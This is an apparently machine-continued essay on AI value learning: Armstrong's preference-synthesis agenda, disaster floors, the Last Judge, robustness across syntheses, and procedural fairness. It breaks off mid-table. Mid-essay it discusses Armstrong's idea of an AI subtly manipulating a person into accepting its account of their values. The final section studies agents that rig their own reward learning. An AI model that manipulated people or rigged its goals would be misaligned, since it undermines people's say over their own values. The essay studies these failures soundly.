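Armstrong expects errors like V's because a capable system should notice the obvious disasters. Suppose an AI learns that people dislike pain and considers ending all close relationships because they sometimes hurt. People can see at once that most of us would hate total loneliness. Armstrong argues that a very intelligent AI should see this too, and so would not make that mistake. He finds it hard to imagine a failure that people would clearly recognise as contrary to a proper synthesis but that a smart AI would miss, though he advises care with such arguments.

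The argument also requires that people can recognise every failure. Armstrong thinks they probably could, but this is hard to reconcile with his fear of siren worlds, which look attractive to anyone who inspects them. If E were a siren world, the designers and a system that had learned from them might both fail to notice that E's score of 101 was wrong.

### Safeguards inside the synthesis

Armstrong relies first on very broad preferences, such as a preference against killing everyone, to outweigh bad conclusions drawn from narrower ones. How well this works depends on the common scale. Suppose the preference gives 1 to every world where people are alive and 0 to the rest, and that nobody is alive in a share p of the worlds under consideration. If we rescale so that the best outcome gets 1 and the average gets 0, a world without people scores −(1 − p)/p. The gap between survival and extinction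 is then 1/p.

If one world in a thousand has nobody in it, the gap is 1,000, and hardly any combination of other preferences could outweigh it. If half the worlds are empty, the gap is 2. Armstrong wants the generalised preferences to compare all possible universes, most of which presumably contain no people, so the gap would be barely more than 1. The protection could still be strong, because the system multiplies the gap by the strength of the person's feeling. But a technical decision about which worlds to average over can change the strength of that protection by a factor of a thousand, and few people looking for extinction risks would think to check that decision.

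His precautions about extreme situations also work through the scores. He asks us to imagine someone breeding a human subspecies that strongly wants to be enslaved but doesn't enjoy it. Our intuitions about this case conflict, because our objections to slavery assume coercion and we are used to people mostly enjoying what they want. He thinks a large loss is more likely than a large gain in such situations. He doesn't object to a hugely transformed future as such. The world of *Star Trek* counts as ordinary for this purpose, because its writers built it from concepts their audience already had.

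Suppose A and E, among the five worlds, are so strange that a cautious system takes 60 points off each. W now scores A at 40 and E at 41, so the system chooses B and avoids the disaster, though it loses 10 points by missing A. But Armstrong proposes only a slight penalty for ambiguous extreme situations. If the system takes off 5 points, E still scores 96 and wins. The penalty has to be larger than the lead that the error gives E over B, which is 11 points here, and real designers wouldn't know how large that lead is.

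Armstrong also expects an AI that estimates its uncertainty accurately to be careful. If it knows that people would hate to lose something important but doesn't know what it is, it has a reason to preserve whatever might be important until it learns more.

### Writing a floor down

All of these safeguards are scores that a large enough score elsewhere can outweigh, whereas nothing can outweigh a true floor. Armstrong mentions one way to write a floor as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The function gives 1 if the system obeys all the rules and 0 if it breaks any. A system with this function behaves almost exactly as if certain options were forbidden. Designers could also have the system pick the world with the highest V among those that meet the floor.

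This is simple if the system knows what its actions will lead to, but almost every plan has some chance of ending badly. The 0-or-1 function would then rank plans only by how likely they are to break no rule, and a system that used only this ranking would be extremely cautious. So the designers have to decide how much risk of falling below the floor to accept, and a person's preferences about films, friends or even death don't obviously determine that percentage. Suppose one plan leads to B with a probability of 99% and to E with a probability of 1%, while another leads to C for certain. By U, the first averages 89.1 and the second 60. With a tolerance of 2% the system chooses the first plan, and with a tolerance of 0.5% it chooses the second.

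Someone also has to decide which worlds are below the floor. W's scores can't be used for this, because W scores E at 101, so E would pass any floor based on those scores. The floor needs judgements that don't share W's error, preferably ones that require little inference about particular people. Armstrong notes that even an AI meant only to have a low impact must know that a nuclear war is a big event and that switching on an orange light is not, although both have effects that spread across the universe. He thinks Hitler, Gandhi and the comic-book villain Thanos would all understand what a low-impact AI was, so designers would not need anyone's individual preferences to build one. But people who agree on which events are big can still disagree about which to forbid, since Thanos would recognise a mass killing as a big event and still want it.

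Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style page, suggests that nearly all humans might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, even if they agreed on little else. A minimum standard based on such widely shared prohibitions is easy to defend but very low. The plan for the town would meet it, and so would a world in which a small group ruled everyone else forever. Raising the standard to protect liberty or minorities would make it more useful but would bring back the disagreements that designers hoped to avoid.

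*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed. One correspondent worried that 80% of humanity might vote to strip the other 20% of any say. Yudkowsky admitted that this was a real possibility but refused to add a bill of rights to prevent it. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong, and that a programmer who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world.

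He did think a system should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the AI projected people's growth very far ahead and found an 80% chance that their future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we could not understand, that might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Later in the essay, however, he moved this rule out of the AI's starting design, because the rule might make a mistaken design too hard to replace.

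### The Last Judge

The remaining safeguard in Yudkowsky's scheme was the Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person chosen by the programmers. Before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion, the judge would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Yudkowsky allowed the judge only this veto. A judge who saw world E would reject it, leaving humanity no worse off than before, but could not tell the system to aim for A.

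Programmers who could keep rejecting designs until they found one they liked would be picking the future for everyone else, so Yudkowsky would let them try only about three. Choosing one of three designs gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and choosing one of sixteen would give them 4.

The judge might also refuse a good future. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should be able to veto the future, and imagines how Americans of 1800 would have seen the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led to that. He thinks any future that gets better is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us. He was not sure his scheme needed a Last Judge, and left the question to a later theory of how to verify such a system.

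*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* considers giving the switch to an extrapolated person, meaning a computed prediction of what someone would think after learning and reflecting more. The essay lists several ways this can fail. The switch may not work, or reckless people may remove it because they are sure of their goal. Sensible people may disable it if the judge keeps refusing, especially if they fear that a rival team is about to launch something worse. A judge like Yudkowsky's visitors from 1800 would make this last failure more likely, because someone who finds good futures horrifying will refuse often, and the team will learn to ignore the refusals.

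In the essay's main example, the designers mean to extrapolate a man called Steve, but they have misunderstood what a human mind is, and their procedure produces a different mind. This mind knows it did not come from a human being and feels it has no right to veto a human project, so it approves a terrible plan. Steve can't object, because he doesn't understand what is wrong with the plan. The AI has exactly the goal that the designers' definitions gave it, and no reason to question that goal. The essay argues only against relying on the switch, which it compares to a seatbelt that is dangerous to a driver who thinks it protects against everything.

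Using a living human judge avoids the mistake about Steve, but a living judge can refuse only what they understand. An extrapolated judge understands more but may no longer share the values of the person it stands for. For a plan as ordinary as reorganising a town, the human judge seems clearly better. The choice is harder for stranger outcomes, where approximations are also most likely to go wrong.

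### Objections from readers

One reader of the agenda objected to the loneliness argument because Armstrong seemed to want designers to build the synthesis algorithm separately and feed its result to the AI. If so, the AI's intelligence would not be evidence that the algorithm would work well. Armstrong replied that the argument concerned only the value of approximating the ideal. The reader then restated the argument to say that if the ideal synthesis is a good definition of someone's preferences, a clever AI's approximation of it should have no problems that people could identify.

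Armstrong's argument still depends on the condition that the ideal synthesis captures what we care about. Asked how anyone could be confident of this, he answered that much of the agenda argues for it, especially the part on avoiding disasters, and that it needed more research. The objection succeeds against any reading of his argument that drops the condition. If U itself ranked E highest, a better approximation would only deliver E more reliably. The case for U therefore has to rest on the safeguards and on whatever testing people can do.

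Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet extend another reader's preference for conscious experiences to every physical system, but he thought the difficulty arose earlier, in symbol grounding, which means working out what the concepts in someone's head refer to. He would test a proposed link by prediction. If a pattern of brain activity supposedly stands for hunger but appears only when the person is having sex, the link is wrong. This test seems sensible for hunger or rabbits, but it is much less clear what observation would confirm that someone's concept of consciousness applies to an unfamiliar machine. The reader thought people settle such questions by doing philosophy, and that an AI might have to learn to do the same.

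The podcast's host, Lucas Perry, raised a more general worry, that perhaps designers should drop Armstrong's hand-made categories and let a large system learn values from data. He drew on Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods using more computation have usually beaten methods that build in human insight. Armstrong replied that Sutton's examples all have a measure of success, such as winning a game or labelling an image correctly, so designers can check whether a change helped. For a synthesis of preferences, he said, "There is no ideal outcome to compare with." More data can't settle how far to simplify a person's values. In another exchange, he accepted that general methods might learn how people think if someone trained them on the right data, but he said this would not fill the gaps where people have no settled preference.

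He would still test the second half of his procedure by running it in complicated toy environments and looking for surprises. The designers would compare the result with what they expect of a good synthesis, and he thought the tests might also reveal requirements nobody had thought to state.

Armstrong suggested that, because people tend to reject a machine's account of their values, designers who were confident that a synthesis was pretty safe might want the AI to manipulate the person subtly towards accepting it. A reader asked why the AI should not let people object and change the synthesis as they liked, and pointed out that anyone who discovered the manipulation would have more reason to rebel. An adequacy standard based only on outcomes would permit the manipulation if the person ended up in a world that scored well and was above the floor, unless the synthesis itself counted the manipulation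 as a loss.

### What became of the programme

In September 2019 Armstrong described the agenda as version 0.9, still in alpha or beta, and said he would refine it before publishing version 1. When a reader later asked for open problems, he pointed to a toy model of preference learning and said the ideal would be to make its ideas work better and more generally.

By 2022 he was working on concept extrapolation, the difficulty within the agenda of extending a concept to new situations. An AXRP interview gives the example of an AI that can tell whether a picture contains a hot dog and then encounters a new combination of sausage and bread. The interview also considers whether a concept can be extended in only one way. If it can be extended in several sensible ways, designers still need some standard of adequacy to choose among them.

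The agenda's aim of producing a utility function has also been criticised. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against treating preferences as the basic material of alignment. It disputes the claims that people roughly maximise a utility function and that rational agents should maximise expected utility. Armstrong doesn't make the first claim, since he starts from the contradictory contents of people's mental models. He wants to end up with a utility function because it is stable. Without one, he says, people's choices depend on the order in which they meet their options, and their values drift. For example, someone who trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie may refuse to trade back for the mousse only because they notice they are going in a circle.

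He also says that a utility function can represent almost any preferences, including a wish to let the order of events decide. This makes the format less restrictive than critics might fear, but it also means that using a utility function does little to show whether a synthesis is adequate, since W is a utility function too.

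## The view that results should hold up across reasonable syntheses

The approximation W scores the worst of the five worlds at 101, and nothing in W shows that this is a mistake. Designers will never have the ideal synthesis U to check it against, but they could also have V, which scores the same world at 0. When two serious attempts to describe one person's values differ this much about one world, the designers have a reason to stop, even if they can't tell which attempt is better.

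Steiner bases his standard on comparing inferred values with other inferred values, which he thinks is the only comparison we can make. He rewrites Goodhart's law to match. He calls the usual version "Absolute Goodhart" because it compares an AI's values with a fixed set of true values. His own version, "Relative Goodhart", compares one model of a person's values with other models of them, especially the models people use without thinking when they talk. The danger is that pushing the world to be extremely good on one interpretation of someone's values will often make it bad on others.

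The old explanations still apply. An option may still rank first by luck, but luck now means that one model has a quirk the others lack. Extreme options are still dangerous, because models that agree about ordinary life may disagree about everything else. The rewriting changes nothing on easy problems, since under every sensible model of the boat's programmers, they want to win the race. Steiner rewrites the explanations because designers can, at least in principle, measure how far apart two models are, whereas Absolute Goodhart relies on their distance from an unknown V, which they can't measure.

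### Signs of trouble

Steiner's own tastes show how acceptable models of one person can disagree. When he says he likes dancing, he is modeling himself in terms of chunks of a day, such as playing computer games or taking the bus. When he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is modeling himself in terms of sensations that last a few seconds. Neither is the real model of Steiner. A system that used only the sugar model might keep him at home eating sugar continually and never let him go dancing. He finds it obvious that this would be wrong. He does like sugar, so the system's mistake is in how it settled the conflict between the two models.

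He also imagines an AI that meets many evenly balanced moral questions and always picks the answer that leads to more paperclips. Each decision is defensible on its own, because people's intuitions are tied. The pattern is still objectionable, though it is hard to say which decision was bad.

A learner can also use a model that the person would reject. Two observers who agree on everything a reluctant addict has done can still describe him differently, one as wanting heroin and the other as not wanting it. The addict has his own view about which description to use, and a learner that ignores it goes wrong even before it does any harm.

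Finally, in some situations all the models stop making sense. We know not to use Newtonian mechanics near the speed of light, but we have no such rule for models of preferences. Steiner suggests finding the limit by building many models that express the same preference in slightly different ways. We can trust them where they broadly agree, and should trust them less as they diverge. The divergence that matters is in what they imply about preferences, because two models may predict exactly the same behaviour and still disagree completely about what the person would want in some situation. That situation is then beyond the limit. In slides for a talk, Armstrong similarly says that a system should be conservative when its models splinter.

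### No hidden heaven

Models of a person's values may disagree about a strange world, with one model scoring it far above anything familiar. Steiner thinks no further fact about the person makes that model correct, so he denies that the world is a paradise that the other models score too low. He thinks we would find only that the notion of human preferences breaks down there, which he counts as bad. Someone who believes in true values has a reason to be tempted by such worlds, because the model with the high score might be right.

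Steiner gives the example of searching for the best possible meal using ten models of someone's taste in food. One meal scores 2 out of 10 under nine of the models and 1,000 out of 10 under the tenth. Its average is 101.8, so a system that averages would choose it over a dinner that scores 7 under every model. This would be a good bet if exactly one model were true and each were equally likely to be the true one, since it would offer a one-in-ten chance of the best meal in history, but there is no such chance if none of them is true. Steiner therefore wants to give pessimistic scores more weight than optimistic ones, an approach he says makes sense only if there is no one true way to model a person.

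That last claim seems too strong, because there is a reason for pessimism that applies even if true values exist. Readers of Armstrong's *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019) discussed it. As with W and V, overrating a terrible option can be ruinous for a strong maximiser, whereas underrating a good one only means missing an opportunity. One reader concluded that a system in doubt should guess low, and that a system which tracked its full uncertainty would do so automatically. When asked four years later, Armstrong said he believed he agreed. Both camps would therefore refuse many of the same meals. They differ only if the tenth model still has a real chance of being true after this correction.

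Steiner's claim also doesn't show that every strange future is bad. If we had modelled the values of an American of 1800 in ten ways, the models would probably have rated the America of 2000 differently, yet few people today would choose to go back. Steiner could answer that people judged each change as it came, rather than jumping to that future because one model rated it highly. But the Armstrong who ends up removing humanity to protect the mountains also approved of every step. The claim is most convincing as a reason not to let a powerful system jump to a future that today's models can't evaluate.

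### Stating the standard

Let S be the set of reasonable syntheses of one person's values, and let u_s(a) be the score that synthesis s gives to action a. Robustness across syntheses requires an action to score at least some floor f under every s in S, or under nearly every one. Several actions may pass, or none, so the system also needs a decision rule. Common ones are:

- **Average:** choose the action with the highest weighted average of u_s(a), with a weight for each synthesis.
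- **Best worst case:** choose the action whose lowest u_s(a) is highest.
- **Smallest maximum regret:** for each synthesis, subtract the action's score from the best score any action gets, and choose the action whose largest such loss is smallest.

The old man's wish for independence competes with his fear of falling. Designers have built one synthesis from how he has chosen to live, one from what he says he wants, and one that gives his worries more weight. He can stay at home alone (A), stay at home with a daily carer (B) or move to a care home (C).

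| Action | Choices | Statements | Worries | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alone at home | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| B: daily carer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C: care home | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Averaging leads to A. The other two rules lead to B, which is not his favourite under either of the first two syntheses but is tolerable under all three. For a decision that is hard to reverse, B looks like the better choice.

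Suppose the designers add a synthesis based on what he said in the week after a burglary, when he could not stand having strangers in the house or being alone there.

| Action | Bad week | Average of four | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alone at home | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| B: daily carer | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| C: care home | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The average still picks A and the regret rule still picks B, but the best-worst-case rule now picks C, the care home. It picks C because of one eccentric synthesis, even though B scores higher than C under the other three. Under this rule, a low enough score on any one synthesis can rule out an action. If an action must score at least 0.6 under every synthesis, B passes before the bad week is added, and no action passes afterwards.

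### Which syntheses count as reasonable

The designers could fix this by throwing out the bad week, but they would need grounds for doing so. Steiner would start by keeping models that treat the person as an agent and explain a lot for their size. This excludes the theories that the old man wanted whatever he did and that he wants to obey the laws of physics. It doesn't exclude the anti-rational reading, which is about as short as the sensible one.

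Steiner also relies on how people want others to model them. If the old man said, "Don't go by that week," the designers could drop the synthesis, and B would again have the best worst case. But he might equally say that the burglary made him notice something he had been ignoring for years. The synthesis would then stay, and letting it rule out B would seem less odd.

To learn which models the old man rejects, the system already needs some model of him. Steiner accepts this circularity. He thinks that where a value learner ends up depends on where it starts, and that some of this dependence is unavoidable, since even choosing to learn the values of humans rather than of the evolution that shaped them is a starting assumption. Designers could at least start from several different sets of models, let each set learn what the old man objects to, and see whether they end up close together. If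 they don't, what counts as "reasonable" depends more on the designers' starting point than on the old man.

The number of syntheses also matters. A reader suggested that Steiner could drop talk of models and just say that a person has many preferences, which sometimes conflict. Steiner accepted the rewording but not the idea that this makes the person a committee of bargaining agents. In a trolley problem, he feels the pull of saving people and of not killing anyone, but he doesn't strike a deal to push the lever one way for a while in exchange for pushing it the other way later. He pictures roughly ten thousand models, most of them overlapping.

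Averaging is sensitive to duplicate syntheses. In the first table, the syntheses from choices and from statements give identical scores. If the designers treated them as one synthesis, A would average 0.6 and B 0.675, so averaging would favor B. Duplicates don't affect the best-worst-case rule or the regret rule, but ten thousand models will almost certainly include an eccentric one, which could determine the result under the best-worst-case rule.

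A system could also get the syntheses to agree by changing the old man. If it persuaded him over several months to love the care home, every later synthesis might score C at 1.0. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a reader described a wizard who brainwashes someone into being a willing slave, and pointed out that most people would want to undo it. Armstrong replied that before the brainwashing, the person had preferences about their future self, and that undoing the brainwashing partly satisfies those preferences. He wants to synthesise the values of a specific person at a specific time. A robustness test needs the same restriction, so the set S must be fixed before the system acts. Someone must then decide when the old man's ordinary changes of mind call for a new set.

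### Whether the scores share a scale

All three rules compare scores from different syntheses, and nothing so far justifies this. Multiplying all of a synthesis's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change how it ranks the old man's options, but it can change which option a rule picks. In the first table, tripling the scores under Worries makes the average pick B instead of A. Halving the original scores makes the regret rule pick A instead of B. Adding 0.8 to the original scores doesn't change either of those rules' picks, but it makes the best-worst-case rule pick A.

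Stretching each synthesis so that its best available action scores 1 and its worst scores 0 fails to separate the actions once the bad week is included. A is worst under Worries, B under the bad week and C under the other two, so each action scores 0 somewhere. The best-worst-case rule and the regret rule therefore both end in a three-way tie. Designers could instead choose two outcomes that every synthesis ranks in the same order, such as a broken hip and a good visit from his brother, and fix those at 0 and 1. This adds another normative assumption, that the gap between the two outcomes matters equally under each synthesis.

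The problem is worse when the models describe the world in different units, as the dancing and sugar models do. Steiner calls comparing such models an open problem and says that anyone who took his picture literally would have to solve it.

One rule ranks one action above another only if the first scores higher under every synthesis. It needs no common scale because it uses only each synthesis's own ordering. In the first table, it ranks B above C but can't compare A with either. After the bad week is added, it can't rank any pair. A system following this rule would then have to hand the question back to the old man. That is probably what it should do here, but the rule could leave a system unable to recommend anything in most hard decisions.

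### Limits on risk

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026), on evaluating AI systems in institutions, proposes a compromise between judging a policy by its average outcome and judging it by its worst case. The evaluator simulates the policy many times, each time drawing a possible world and a set of value parameters, which specify how to weigh one outcome against another. They then estimate how often the policy breaks a hard constraint and the average loss in the worst few per cent of runs, which banks call conditional value at risk. A policy is admissible only if both numbers are below set limits. The evaluator uses expected utility only to choose among admissible policies.

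We can treat each synthesis of the old man's values as one setting of the value parameters. Suppose the designers give the bad-week synthesis a 4% weight and the other three 32% each, and count a score below 0.4 as a violation. Living alone then violates the constraint in 36% of draws, the carer in 4% and the care home in none. If the designers tolerate violations in 5% of draws, the carer and the care home are both admissible, and the carer has the higher average score, 0.66 against 0.5. The bad-week synthesis can no longer rule out the carer by itself, even though nobody has declared it unreasonable.

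But if they tolerate only 3%, the care home wins. The limit on the worst cases can also restore the veto. The carer's average score in the worst 5% of draws is 0.21, so a rule requiring an average of at least 0.4 would exclude the carer. If the bad week had a weight of 1%, that average would be 0.54 and the carer would pass.

Duffey acknowledges that institutions choose the limits, which are not moral facts, and that small changes to them can greatly change which policies pass. The evaluator should study this sensitivity, which also appears in the worked example. The example compares a bold policy with a cautious one over 20 steps, with a 2% chance at each step of entering a bad period that never ends. The bold policy earns 1.2 in each normal step and the cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 in each bad step, and the bold one also loses 10 when the bad period begins. In 200,000 simulated runs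 of each, their average totals were almost equal, at 8.75 for the bold policy and 8.87 for the cautious one. But the bold policy finished at −40 or below in 7.8% of runs, against 2.0% for the cautious one. The cautious policy can reach −40 only if the bad period begins at the first step, so moving the threshold to −41 would reduce its violations to zero.

This example holds the values fixed and varies only the world. It shows convincingly that averages can hide bad outcomes, but it doesn't test how the method handles disagreement about values. Duffey also says that changing the value parameters can reverse a verdict even when the policy's behaviour stays the same, which fits the old man's case.

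The method needs a probability for each setting of the values, but if values are constructed and no synthesis is the true one, it isn't clear what a 4% chance of the bad week could mean. Armstrong distinguishes uncertainty, which more knowledge can remove, from what he calls fuzziness, which it can't. He imagines introducing someone to population ethics in a hundred simulated conversations. The person endorses total utilitarianism in 45 of them, average utilitarianism in 15 and some compromise in 40. After that, there is nothing more to learn about the person's potential opinions. Designers could round the result to total utilitarianism, keep the proportions, give the three views equal weight, or combine them so that none does too badly. Armstrong considers all of these valid. On this view, the 4% is a decision about how much influence the bad week should have. Duffey's demand that evaluators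 state such assumptions openly is then useful mainly because it shows who made that decision.

### Checking whether the free choices matter

Armstrong hopes that none of the free choices in his procedure leads to a disaster, and designers can test this by varying them. For example, they could vary how finely they group similar preferences, how far they simplify the general rules, which worlds they average over when setting the scale, how much they penalise ambiguity, and whether they add up preferences about oneself or protect the lowest. Three settings for each of these five choices would give 243 syntheses of the same person's preferences.

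The designers should take the favourite action under each of the 243 syntheses and score it under the other 242. Armstrong's hope holds if no favourite scores below the floor under any of them. Counting how often the favourites differ would not test this, since he expects them to differ. In the old man's case, the favourites under the four syntheses are A, A, B and C. A falls to 0.2 under Worries and B to 0.1 under the bad week, so the hope holds if the floor is 0.1 but not if it is 0.4.

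In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applies his whole procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences. He built the model partly to find out where the procedure works badly, and he reports that working through it suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. A small first version of the test would run the old method and the cleaner one on this agent.

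Passing this test would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 243 syntheses would start from the same partial preferences and share anything their designers didn't think to vary. They could all score a siren world highly. Failing would be more informative, since a single bad cross-score would show that a technical choice assumed to be harmless was not. The designers should also start with everyday actions and gradually add stranger ones. If Steiner is right, the syntheses will agree about the everyday actions and disagree more as the actions get stranger.

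### When every option is unfamiliar

In his post on distant situations, Armstrong applies his penalty for ambiguity wherever the associations behind a strong preference no longer hold. He quotes Douglas Adams's scene about an animal bred to want to be eaten. Once such an animal exists, eating it seems better than eating one that objects. But Armstrong's rule applies to the earlier decision about whether to create it, and he thinks meat grown in a vat is better than willing livestock. He measures distance by how well our moral concepts still apply, so ancient China is further from us than *Star Wars* is.

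The person may never have asked for this penalty, and Armstrong admits that it overrides them to some extent. Other preferences can outweigh the penalty. He notes that the old associations around sexuality have already broken down, and that someone might always have wanted to respect their own later reflection on such things and be content with the result.

Armstrong also admits that the rule is biased towards the status quo. A reader tested this by imagining a world where everyone is happy because their desires fit together perfectly, but nobody can conceive of liberty. If we shouldn't change those people to be like us, the reader argued, it is unclear why we should refuse to become like them. The reader eventually agreed that the cases were ambiguous and that some bias was justified, but worried that it would allow only changes that make nobody worse off. Armstrong answered that the bias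 protects the values, not the present state of the world, so once the values are settled, a system can accept one person's loss for another's larger gain. He also accepts that people who started with other values would get a different synthesis.

Other proposals for caution, such as penalising large side effects or using quantilizers, which choose at random among the better ordinary options, also keep a system close to familiar situations. Steiner points out that they do little to address harm in those situations and don't let people say how they want the system to model them.

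Caution is harder to apply when every option is unfamiliar. One of Steiner's readers had suggested that we trust our own future judgement in strange situations because we have no alternative, and might trust a sufficiently human-like AI for the same reason. Steiner replied that he wouldn't trust his own evaluations in strange situations, especially ones selected because his evaluations of them are strange, and that he would want a trustworthy AI to recognize those situations and avoid them. The reader agreed about situations selected in this way, but said that sometimes no option is familiar, because the future differs from the past and people will want advanced AI to invent new technologies.

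Steiner's reply is effective against a system that searches for extreme scores, but it gives no guidance when staying away isn't possible. His definition of the limit, which is based on disagreement between models, is more helpful. A new vaccine may be unlike any earlier medicine, but in every reasonable model of a patient, the patient would rather not catch the disease. By that measure, much new technology is familiar enough to judge.

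In the remaining cases, even inaction leads to outcomes the models disagree about, perhaps because other AI systems are already changing the world. A penalty that is the same for every option doesn't change their ranking. If the penalty grows with the amount of disagreement, the system can still prefer the option its models disagree about least. That option might be one that every model scores as mediocre, or one that the models agree about only because they contain the same mistake.

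## The view that the process should be judged, not the result

The adequacy standard and robustness across syntheses both depend on a plan's scores, and neither can reveal a mistake that all the syntheses share. A procedural standard tests how the learner reached its result. In the case of the old man who is afraid of falling, designers applying this standard would check what evidence about him the learner used, whether he could object to its plan, and who decided how much the week after the burglary should count.

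### Rawls's three cases

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. In perfect procedural justice, we know independently what the right result is and have a method that is sure to produce it. If people want equal slices of a cake, one of them can cut it and take the last slice. In imperfect procedural justice, we know what the right result would be but have only a fallible method. A court should convict exactly those who committed the crime, but it can follow every rule and convict an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for the result, and any result is fair if a fair procedure produced it. In Rawls's example, if gamblers freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whoever ends up with it.

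If people have true values, a value learner is like the court, because it can do everything properly and still miss them. If values are constructed, it is more like the gamblers. But even without an independent standard, a result is right only if people actually carried out a fair procedure to reach it. Rawls points out that nobody can defend a distribution of money by saying that fair bets could have produced it. By the same reasoning, a learner can't justify moving the old man to a care home by predicting that he would have agreed after a proper conversation. The prediction could be wrong about how the conversation would have gone, just as a trial can reach the wrong verdict.

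If values are only partly constructed, some independent standards also remain. The learner can still be wrong about what a medicine does, or overlook the old man's wish to see his brother. A disaster floor adds another standard. Rawls called a similar mixture in politics quasi-pure procedural justice. Principles of justice rule out some laws, and any remaining law is just if the legislature enacts it properly. Value learning with a floor has the same structure. The process can fail by letting through a plan below the floor, but among the plans above it, the right one is whichever the process selects.

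### The argument for fair processes

Iason Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, makes the most developed argument for judging by process. His argument concerns whole societies rather than one person's conflicting wishes. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he points out that designers can align an AI only with somebody's beliefs about value, not with value itself, so the dispute over whether objective values exist matters less than it seems to.

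Gabriel, following Rawls, argues that even a team that discovered the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. If the team built the theory into a powerful AI, they would be imposing it on people who rejected it, which could lead to a form of domination. He concludes that designers should look for principles that people who disagree about values could all accept as fair. The strongest feature of his argument is that it gives a reason to care about process whether or not there are true values.

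People can agree on principles for a particular subject for different reasons. Some support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they see rights as part of a contract between state and citizen. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Another method is his veil of ignorance, under which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* explains that many regard this choice as fair because nobody can bias it in their own favour. DeepMind's (2020) summary of Gabriel's work adds social choice, the study of how to combine many people's views into one decision.

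In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling develop the argument further. They object that the usual proposals, that an AI should follow human intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance to systems that serve many parties in many settings. They also think these proposals neglect the need to justify an AI's behaviour to the people it influences. They would instead align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest impartial deliberation as a way to identify such principles.

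*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines what a democratic process could add. We don't know the right rules for an AI, or whether right rules exist, so we can't justify a set of rules by showing that they are right. A political justification would have to take the place of that theoretical one. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising reason to want a political justification is that an AI's rules can coerce people. For example, an assistant that refuses to buy meat restricts its user according to someone else's values, but only if the user can't easily buy meat another way.

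People who hold this view separate it from the claim that large groups tend to be right. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to pick the correct option, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, it is already about 98%. But the theorem applies only if one option is correct regardless of the vote, so people who think values are constructed can't rely on it for questions whose answers are constructed.

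The word "process" can also mislead, because it can mean either the training technique or the way the values were chosen. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourced judgements, human ratings and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on a written list of principles, all lack political legitimacy on controversial moral questions. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a system, and that either experts or the public could supply the values. Knowing that a company trained its model on human ratings therefore tells us little about whether the values were chosen fairly.

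The argument only partly applies to one person, because the old man isn't a society of citizens. But designers who settle his conflicts for him also impose something on him, and Armstrong suspects that people who reject a machine's account of their values object mainly to how the machine reached it.

### Keeping the learner from steering

A procedural standard is only useful if someone can check whether a process meets it. One requirement is that the learner must not steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this requirement precisely for an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. Such an agent can get more reward by making its own goal easier.

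Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and takes the answer as final. Being a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right career, and being a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost a point whichever career was right, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

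A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h of actions and observations. The expected reward function after h is the sum of P(R | h) × R over all R. The process is *unriggable* if the average of this sum over possible histories is the same whatever policy the agent follows. It is *uninfluenceable* if R depends only on the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal R but not change it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask decides the career.

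Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope, where each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They compared the standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. They counted her answer as correct.

| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's score |
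|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
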